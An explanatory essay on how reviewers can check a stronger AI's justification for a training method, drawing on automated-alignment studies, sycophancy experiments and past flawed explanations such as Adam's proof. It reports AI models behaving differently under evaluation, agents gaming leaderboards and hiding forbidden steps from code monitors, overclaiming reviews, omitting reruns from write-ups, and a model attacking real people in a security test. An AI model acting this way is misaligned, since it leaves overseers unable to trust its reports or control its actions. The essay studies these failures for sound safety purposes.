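# Checking a stronger AI's justification of its own proposed training method

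## Why a training method might be judged by its explanation

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. For the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents, much of that effort goes into training. Developers choose examples, an objective to optimise and various settings, and the training run adjusts the model until its behaviour changes. A training method is a recipe like this for turning one model into another with intended properties.

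Until recently, people invented these training methods themselves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has now had AI agents devise and run training against faults such as deception, and a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe would hand AI systems more and more of the research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the proposal as a sequence of agents. Agent N works with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1, which is more capable. The research ends with an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability looks high enough, people deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the research on Agent N+2.

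At some point in this sequence, people will be asking a system that knows more than they do how to train a safe successor. It returns a training method and a justification, a written account of what the method does, why it works and what supports those claims. A reviewer must then accept or reject the justification. It is sound if its premises are true and its steps support its conclusion, but an unsound justification can read just as well.

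### The circle in testing the successor

Reviewers should read an AI's reasons for its training method because they cannot judge the successor's safety only by watching how it behaves. They can check many other properties that way. If the AI promises a better chess player, for example, they can train the successor and have it play chess. But the conduct that matters most for safety happens in situations that nobody can stage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot put a model where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. Developers therefore measure proxies for safety, such as scores on honesty tests or results on weaker models. Those tests would not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested.

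A pass may be only weak evidence. Suppose the reviewer starts with a one-in-five chance that the method produces a test-only model. If both kinds of model are certain to pass, the chance after a pass is still one in five. If a test-only model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to one in nine (0.2 × 0.5, divided by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). To know which figure applies, the reviewer must know how well such a model would recognize a test and what it would do then. That depends on how the training affected the model, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

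There is already evidence for this worry. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

There is less evidence about whether models act on the possibility of being tested than about whether they consider it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of how far behaviour changed, or in which direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt included an added line stating that the environment was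 part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the related model Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models, and all six did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Describing the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect. Test scores can therefore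 understate how safely a model behaves in real use as well as overstate it, so the reviewer has a score that needs correcting but doesn't know whether to correct it up or down.

### Judging the reasons instead

The alternative to testing a method is to ask why it should work. A reviewer who understands why a method produces an honest model can draw some conclusions about how the model will behave in situations outside the test, including those too dangerous to try. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that developers could plausibly be better at reasoning about which training set-ups lead to aligned systems than at measuring how aligned the results are. In that case, picking whatever scores best on the available measures might be worse than following the process that people have most reason to believe in. This depends on reviewers being able to follow the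 reasoning, and people disagree about whether judging a method is easier than inventing one.

Experiments still matter under this approach because they can support or weaken a claim about why the method works. A test on a small model cannot show how a much stronger one will behave, but the claim it tests may also apply to the stronger model.

A review can answer three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another:

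- Does the account describe the code that developers actually run?
- Does the method have the stated effect?
- Is the stated cause the real one, so that the effect should carry over to a stronger model?

The mechanism claim is the part of a justification that says why the training method works. A reviewer relies on this claim when judging a method for training a successor, because nobody has yet tried the method on a model that strong. A doctor who wants to give children a drug tested on adults is in a roughly similar position. The trial may have been run correctly and shown that patients recover, even though the drug works differently from how its makers think. The adults still benefit, but the doctor is relying on the makers' explanation to predict how the drug will affect children.

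### An example: curing agreement with users' mistakes

Language models tend to go along with what users believe, a fault known as sycophancy. A model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney when the user mentions thinking that it is Sydney. Imagine that people ask a very capable AI for a cure, and that it hands back a justification with these parts:

- Procedure: collect questions in which the user states an opinion. Remove the opinion and record the model's own answer. Put the opinion back, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway.
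- Mechanism claim: the model agrees because it seeks the user's approval. The training takes away that pull, so the model's own knowledge decides.
- Evidence: after this training, a small model agrees far less often with users who suggest wrong answers to new questions, and it does as well as before on a general exam.
- Assumptions: the model answers well when no opinion is present, and the opinion itself carries no useful information.
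- Conclusion: the successor will tell users the truth in every setting.

The AI and its justification are invented. The procedure is real, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it under the name bias-augmented consistency training. For each question the training minimises

L(θ) = −log p_θ(a | question with opinion),

where a is the answer that the original model gave to the question without the opinion, and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to it. Truth appears nowhere in this expression. Its target is whatever the model would have answered anyway, so a model that gets 70 questions in 100 right unaided would, after perfect training, get 70 right with a user talking to it. On the other 30 it would hold to its mistake, even against a user who knew better.

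Irpan and colleagues found that the procedure reduced sycophancy without lowering exam scores. Their conclusions are much more limited than the invented AI's. They state that the method assumes good behaviour on the unaltered questions, could make a model consistently unsafe, and might train a model to ignore too much.

The first of these assumptions can fail badly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, including the one in the example, to models that had deliberately been made sycophantic. Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The paper's explanation is that such training tends to reinforce whatever behaviour is already stable in the model, good or bad. Few developers would start from a model deliberately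 made sycophantic, but a reviewer who overlooks the assumption can't know how far their own model is from that case.

The evidence is misleading in a less obvious way, because the user is wrong in every test question. A model that ignored users entirely would get a perfect score. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found something close to this when they trained two small open models with four methods of this family. Hints at the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints at a wrong one. This might be expected from the training data, where the hint was right in 239 questions and Gemma, one of the two models, had answered 144 of those wrongly without it. The example's procedure thus trained Gemma to keep its wrong answer on those 144 questions, even though the user had supplied the right one. *Sycophancy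 Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the same trade-off for other interventions, where stopping a model from yielding to mere pressure can also stop it from yielding to evidence.

Even a real drop in agreement with users may come from a bias toward one answer option. One of the four methods left Gemma answering "D" to 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model with that bias appears to resist users who suggest A, B or C.

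The claim that models agree with users to please them sounds like common sense, which is a reason to be careful with it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) put false claims into the prompts of four frontier models and varied the source. The models also followed claims from third parties and reference works, and followed an apparently credible source far more often than the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference. On this account, the model gives too much weight to any claim in its prompt, and the wish to please explains much less than people suppose. The cause matters in practice, because if it is the wish to please, a model cured of sycophancy should still accept a correction from a textbook. Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, against 78% for Claude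 Sonnet 5, but it took up the same suggestion from a credible source in only 27%, against 98% for Sonnet. Some of its apparent honesty may therefore be a reluctance to accept suggestions from any source.

Gupta and colleagues also trained Gemma on its own answers to prompts that contained no opinion. This alone produced two thirds of the full procedure's reduction in following wrong suggestions. On Llama, the other model, the same control made the problem worse. So the drop that the AI cites as evidence is real, but it does little to show whether the model learned to ignore the opinion.

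The AI's description of the procedure doesn't say where in the prompt the opinion goes. This affects the results, though it seems too small a point to ask about. When Gupta and colleagues always put the hint before the question during training, the example's method worked much less well on hints that came after the answer options, and when the hint came at the end of the prompt, Llama followed wrong hints more than before. Varying the position during training extended the benefit to hints at the end of the prompt but halved it for Llama when the hint came first. The same one-sentence description would fit both versions of the code. Gupta and colleagues also found that merging the trained changes into the model's weights at a lower numerical precision, a routine step that a write-up might well omit, changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance they had set in advance.

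The conclusion goes far beyond everything above it. The evidence concerns wrong suggestions on exam questions, but "the truth" also covers subjects on which the model is mistaken, and "every setting" includes cases where a model might mislead people for reasons unrelated to their opinions. A reader who has checked the procedure and figures may accept the conclusion because the parts that were easy to check were correct.

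### Three ways for the error to get there

If the reviewer finds that the mechanism claim is false, the AI may have made an honest mistake. A long line of research attributes sycophancy to training for human approval, and an AI that learned from those papers could repeat their account in good faith. Honest mistakes happen wherever the subject is hard, and nothing concentrates them where the reviewer is likely to miss them. But they may not look like human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that reveals a test to the model taking it by naming a file scheming_test.py, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

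The error may also come from how the AI learned to write research. If human graders scored its earlier work, training removed the errors they noticed and left those they missed. For example, suppose the work had 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and graders caught 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly what they catch, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. That is half as many errors as before, but a reviewer with the same detection rates would now find only 18% of them, down from 50%. Bowkis and colleagues make this point without numbers. The effect requires no ill will on the AI's part. An AI trained this way might write "in every setting" because graders liked firm conclusions, and might test only users who are wrong because no grader asked about the others.

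Or the AI may be deceiving the reviewer. It might, for example, recommend the method because it knows the successor will ignore people who try to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues treat such sabotage as a separate danger and argue that automated research could go catastrophically wrong even without it. The difference matters to a reviewer because a deceptive AI knows where the flaw is, so questioning it or examining its internal workings might in principle expose the flaw. An honestly mistaken AI has no such knowledge to reveal, and the same may be true of one that training has shaped to please.

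The text of a justification will often not show whether a false step is a mistake, a convenient belief or a lie. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted during an AISI security test to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when someone asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning fits all three explanations. A reviewer who finds a false step in a justification faces the same uncertainty and must also decide how much of the rest of the document to trust, since only a deceptive author would have arranged the rest to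 hide that step.

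## How AI-written accounts of training methods are produced and checked today

AI systems already write justifications for training methods. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents built on its model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 methods to mitigate ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before running it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the revised version of the study, gives enough detail to trace one of these justifications from the first literature search to the final score.

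### From literature survey to score

Work on each fault begins with reading. Four agents search for earlier methods and write each one into a shared survey, with a recipe for reproducing it. Five research agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing defines the fault, names the benchmarks that will measure it and gives the untrained model's score on each, but it shows no test questions. Each research agent repeats this cycle:

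1. It reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes a "mini-paper" on its first choice, along with the program that would carry it out.
3. Two AI monitors check the program, one against the study's rules and the other against the mini-paper.
4. If both approve, the program trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

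The rules forbid copying answers from a stronger model and using benchmark data, so any gain has to come from the method itself. For each benchmark the evaluator computes

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. It then takes the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method lifts three benchmarks from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55. It has closed 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of the gaps, and its overall score is the cube root of their product, about 0.36. With no gain at all on the third benchmark, the score would be zero, where an ordinary average would still give 0.47.

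### What a mini-paper contains

A mini-paper has a title, a neutral abstract, and a motivation section that gives a first-principles argument for why the fault arises and why this method should fix it. It must cite at least five earlier works, state the training objective as an equation, describe the data and settings, and declare any outside models used. It reports no results. The system freezes the text under a permanent identifier before training starts and attaches it to the score afterwards, so the agent can't adjust its explanation to fit the outcome.

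This protection is only partial. The agent has already read the scores of earlier methods, some of them similar to its own. People also look at the winning mini-paper only after seeing the results of about 150 methods for that fault. The highest-scoring method will come with an explanation written in advance, whether or not that explanation is right.

The abridged example in Chen and colleagues' paper is "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO", a method meant to cure sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The agent claims, roughly, that the model abandons correct answers when a user pushes back because earlier training rewarded agreement. It argues that imitating good replies gives the model something to copy but never lowers the probability of caving, and that training that explicitly lowers this probability should teach a general disposition to hold a well-supported position.

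To build the data, the program has the model answer a question and then appends a stock challenge ("Are you sure? I think it is ..."). The same model, under two contrasting instructions, writes one reply that keeps the answer and one that gives in. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the first reply by minimising

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

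Here x is the conversation up to and including the challenge, y_w is the reply that holds firm, and y_l is the reply that concedes. π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under an unchanged copy, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves the probability of y_l, the loss falls to about 0.63.

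A careful reader can find a problem here without running any experiments. The abstract calls the preferred reply the model's "original, evidence-consistent stance", but the data as described includes no check that the first answer was right. Like consistency training, the method would therefore also teach the model to defend its mistakes.

The loss has a known weakness too. It depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other, so halving the probability of holding firm and cutting the probability of conceding to an eighth of its original value would also bring the loss to 0.63. A human researcher in the same study, working on deception, avoided DPO for a related reason and cited an experiment in which DPO had cut a model's refusals from 74.4% to 33.4%. The agent's abridged paper doesn't mention the risk.

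### Comparing the paper with the code

The second monitor rejects a method if the code differs materially from the mini-paper's description, or if the paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the run. Any edit to the code requires a new approval, and the evaluator scores only approved code.

This comparison addresses one of the three questions a review can answer, whether the account describes the code that actually runs. The benchmarks address whether the method has the stated effect. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the stated cause is the real one. In the DPO example, the monitor would not object, because the code never checks the first answers and the paper describes it that way.

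The comparison can fail even at what it is meant to check, because the monitor has to know which details matter. The example's settings include merging the trained weights into the model but don't give the numerical precision for that step, which Gupta and colleagues found can change results. Chen and colleagues report no error rate for this monitor. When they collected training-set sizes from the mini-papers, they warned that any mismatch between paper and code would carry over into the figures.

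AI reviewers also skip material. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they opened every file. Each method in the Anthropic study is one self-contained program, so a monitor has less to skip.

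After the runs, another monitor read the full records, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. Most of these agents had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step to get the proposal approved. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

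In one follow-up experiment that bears on causes, Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy while restricting what the agents could propose. When the agents could use only plain imitation of example answers, with any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one further objective, which keeps the model's output close to that of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These results fit the DPO example's criticism of imitation but give less support to its remedy, preference optimisation, since most of the improvement came in a run that forbade it. Each condition was run only once, and the experiment compared broad kinds of method, so it did not test any individual mini-paper's claim.

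### What the scores established

The August version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flawed measures of success. For every fault, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had worked against. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and to almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool that uses another model to invent conversations meant to provoke the fault.

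Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team worked against only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model processes), its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative score means it did worse than the untrained model. Even with several benchmarks, the ranking near the top may mean little. For deception, the winner scored 5.7 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4. The untrained model scored 7.5.

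A method must also avoid making the model much less capable. The evaluator tests this with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these sets lies entirely below the untrained model's. For a model that gets 70% of 200 items right, the interval is about plus or minus 6 points, so the score must drop by about 13 points before the method is rejected. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

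The mini-paper for the best deception method shows that a high score may be weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The agent trained the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, and argued that this would force the model to respond to truth itself rather than learn to contradict everything. The method closed 82% of the gap. But the pairs draw on only about 50 facts, the training data contained several other kinds of example, and Chen and colleagues report no run without the pairs. The agent also expected the fix to generalise "without a capability tax", but instruction-following fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, including deception, though some of that drop could be noise.

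Comparing the agents with people is harder than the headline result suggests. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method won on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't change a setting and try again if their method failed the capability check. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents' score is also the highest of about 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a measurement error with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

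The mini-papers get harder to read as a run goes on. Claude Sonnet 5 graded their complexity, which rose over time for every fault. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A reviewer who reads only the papers for the highest-scoring methods will therefore tend to see more complicated ones, though the added complexity may not be why those methods worked. Reading all 1,601 papers at half an hour each would take about 800 hours.

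In most of the study, a strong agent trained much weaker models. In one test that came closer to training a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 supplied training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on a capability index). Sonnet could not propose new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was working to raise the checkpoint's score on this same audit.

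No one had to find an explanation convincing at any point in this process. The August version states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revision refers more cautiously to benchmarks chosen in advance, but the procedure is the same. The leaderboard ranks methods by score, whether or not their justifications are sound. This is a sensible way to choose fixes for faults that public tests can measure, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose these ten.

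### Where a high score misleads

Anthropic researchers had used a similar arrangement in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels each method recovered. Two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after a week of tuning known methods, while the agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct labels scored 80%, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

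Some methods in that study scored well for unintended reasons. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct. Choosing that answer uses neither the weak model's labels nor the strong model's knowledge. None of the researchers had foreseen such shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns like this also did well on test data from a different source, so a method can pass a held-out test for an unintended reason if the same pattern is present in both datasets.

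Another case shows how understanding why a method works could help a reviewer. One method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own preference between two answers. In Anthropic's production training it yielded a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to preferences on the new data that were too faint to correct much, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them might have helped. A reviewer could not have predicted this result from the score of 0.78, but one who knew that the method depended on these preferences could have measured them first.

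Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' proposals, and checking the ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to verify if developers keep rewarding only the outcome.

### Accounts written after the results

A mini-paper contains no results for its author to inflate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents wrote up their work after running experiments. The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Their task was to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance.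 Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out.

Both write-ups also described mechanisms in detail that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the accounts were not directly untrue. Someone checking the paper against the code might well find no fault, since a mechanism can be implemented exactly as described and still contribute almost nothing. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training were no more forthcoming. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the published technique, but did not mention it. Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

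Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model also used for the 1,601 mini-papers, and did all the engineering unaided. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

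One agent tried a few signals from a model's internals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. One human reviewer called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already raised the same objection, but among many minor ones, and the agents tended to answer criticism by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the logs, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims as the evidence went against them. The work was still hard to check, though. The other human reviewer found the text so heavily hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

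The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether it can recognise a good one. The human verdicts are also limited, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that one model or set-up caused them. The human reviewers had spent months on the questions they were judging, an advantage that people reviewing a more capable AI's training method would often lack.

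## How well experts judge a training method from its written account

In three cases, researchers widely accepted an explanation of a training method and later found it was wrong. Other researchers had written these explanations, with no evident wish to mislead, and their readers knew the field about as well as they did. A reviewer would have a harder job judging a more capable AI's explanation.

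### Adam's convergence proof

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Each step depends on the gradient, which gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight, and an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced what became one of the most popular optimizers. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g, and another, v, of their squares:

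m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

It then moves the weight by −α_t m_t / √v_t, where α_t sets the scale of step t. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages.

Kingma and Ba supported Adam with experiments and a theorem. The theorem imagines a series of rounds. In each round the optimizer picks a point x_t and only then learns the loss function f_t, which is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The regret after T rounds is

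R(T) = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*)],

where x* is the best single point in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that, under a few conditions such as bounded gradients and a step scale that shrinks as 1/√t, the average regret R(T)/T goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√T. In the long run, Adam would do as well on average as the best fixed choice.

The mistake is in how the proof bounds a sum. Apart from a constant, the sum consists of terms of the form

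(x_t − x*)² × (√v_t/α_t − √v_{t−1}/α_{t−1}).

The proof replaces every squared distance with the largest possible one. The differences between successive values of √v/α then cancel, leaving only the last value. But this gives an upper bound only if none of the differences is negative. Suppose √v/α takes the values 1, 10 and 1 while the squared distances are 4, 4 and 0. The true sum is 4×1 + 4×9 + 0×(−9) = 40, but the supposed upper bound is 4×1 = 4. Negative differences occur in Adam because its running average gives old gradients less and less weight, so v can fall.

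In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) gave a counterexample that a reader can follow by hand. The optimizer chooses x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx in every third round and −x in the other two, with C greater than 2. If C = 3, the losses over three rounds add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. Plain gradient descent, which follows the slope, moves x by −3, +1 and +1 times its step size, so x moves toward −1 overall.

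For C = 3, their construction sets β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. The average v then settles into a cycle of about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. In units of the step scale, Adam's three moves are:

- −3/√8.21 = −1.05
- +1/√1.72 = +0.76
- +1/√1.07 = +0.97

The net movement is +0.68, in the wrong direction, because Adam divides the one large, informative gradient by a large number and the two small, misleading ones by small numbers. It drifts to x = 1, the worst point available, and from then on its regret is at least 2 in every three rounds, so the average regret never falls to zero. The negative difference appears here too. Leaving out a constant, √v_t/α_t drops from 28.6 in round 100 to 13.2 in round 101.

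Nobody would normally set β₂ to 0.1, since Kingma and Ba recommend 0.999. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, a condition that the usual settings satisfy, there is a problem on which Adam fails. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. They had a practical reason to look for such a problem, because people had already noticed that optimizers of this kind sometimes failed when large, informative gradients were rare.

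The theorem offered to justify Adam is false as stated, but the method remains in wide use, apparently wider than the corrected version that Reddi and colleagues proposed, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026). Better arguments for Adam now exist. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) proves convergence under different assumptions and with suitable parameters. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) notes that the problem in the general counterexample is chosen only after β₁ and β₂ are fixed.

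The counterexample first appeared in 2018, more than three years after the theorem. Others had relied on the theorem in the meantime, and *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restates it and says that Kingma and Ba "prove" it. Reddi and colleagues also found problems in two of the proof's lemmas. Under one of them, Σ|g_t|/√t is at most 2G times the length of the vector of gradients, where G is a bound on their size. With one gradient of 0.1 and G = 0.1, that gives 0.1 ≤ 0.02, which is false.

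The researchers who corrected the proof also missed errors. AMSGrad, the version by Reddi and colleagues, never lets the value it divides by decrease, which removes the negative differences. But Tran and Le (2019) showed in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that its convergence proof was also faulty, because it treated parameters as equal when they were not. The original proof contained the same mistake. Another group had noticed that Adam's convergence argument relied on an unproved lemma. Akrout and Tweed (2021) showed in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* that this lemma was false, and proved a modified version that could replace it.

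### Batch normalization

A sufficiently careful reader could have found Adam's error from the written account alone, but this was not true of batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015). The method adjusts the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. For each small batch of training examples, it subtracts the batch's mean from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. With this method, an image classifier reached the same accuracy as without it in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

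Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. While a network trains, its early layers keep changing, so the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps changing too, and those layers have to readjust. They argued that normalization helped by holding those distributions steady. The explanation is coherent and fits the name of the method, and it was the standard one for about three years.

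Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to later layers. They added random noise after each normalization layer and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step, which made those inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. If stability were the cause, most of the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and much better than the network without normalization.

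They proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so that larger steps are safe. Whether or not this is the full explanation, the method outlasted its original justification. Neither checking the 2015 paper against its code nor repeating its results would have revealed the problem with that justification, because the code and results were both fine.

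### Rewards given at random

Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a language model at mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards those that match the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The obvious explanation for the improvement is that the rewards identify the right answers.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave out rewards at random instead of for correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, rose by 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so rewards with no information produced almost three quarters of that gain. Even rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

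A short calculation shows why this was surprising. In its simplest form, the average update is E[r ∇log π(y)], where r is the reward, y the answer and π(y) its probability. If r is independent of y, this equals E[r] × E[∇log π(y)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. Random rewards should therefore change the model in no consistent direction.

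Shao and colleagues traced the gain to a clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. The rule treats increases and decreases differently, and they argued that it favours whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model already tended to reason by writing code, which correlated with higher accuracy, and random rewards made it do so more often.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, pointed to another cause. When given the first 60% of a problem from the same test set, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests it had seen the problems before. It could not do this with a benchmark released later. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule that favours existing tendencies could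 also bring out memorised answers.

Training with correct rewards does raise scores, but for this model the rise was poor evidence that it had learned from being told which answers were right. If much of the rise came from memory, the claim that training improved the model's mathematical reasoning is also in doubt. Researchers discovered this by running a control that should not have raised scores and repeating it on other model families.

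Someone eventually found the fault in all three of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how often accepted explanations are wrong. Estimating how well experts judge requires comparing their verdicts with what happens afterwards.

### Ratings before and after the work is done

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) made this comparison for research proposals on new ways of prompting language models. The proposals came from an earlier study, in which experts had rated them without knowing whether a person or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written each one. Forty-three researchers then each carried out one idea. People had written 19 of these ideas and the agent 24. Each researcher chose a topic, was randomly assigned an idea within it, and could change experimental details but not the method. Each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out.

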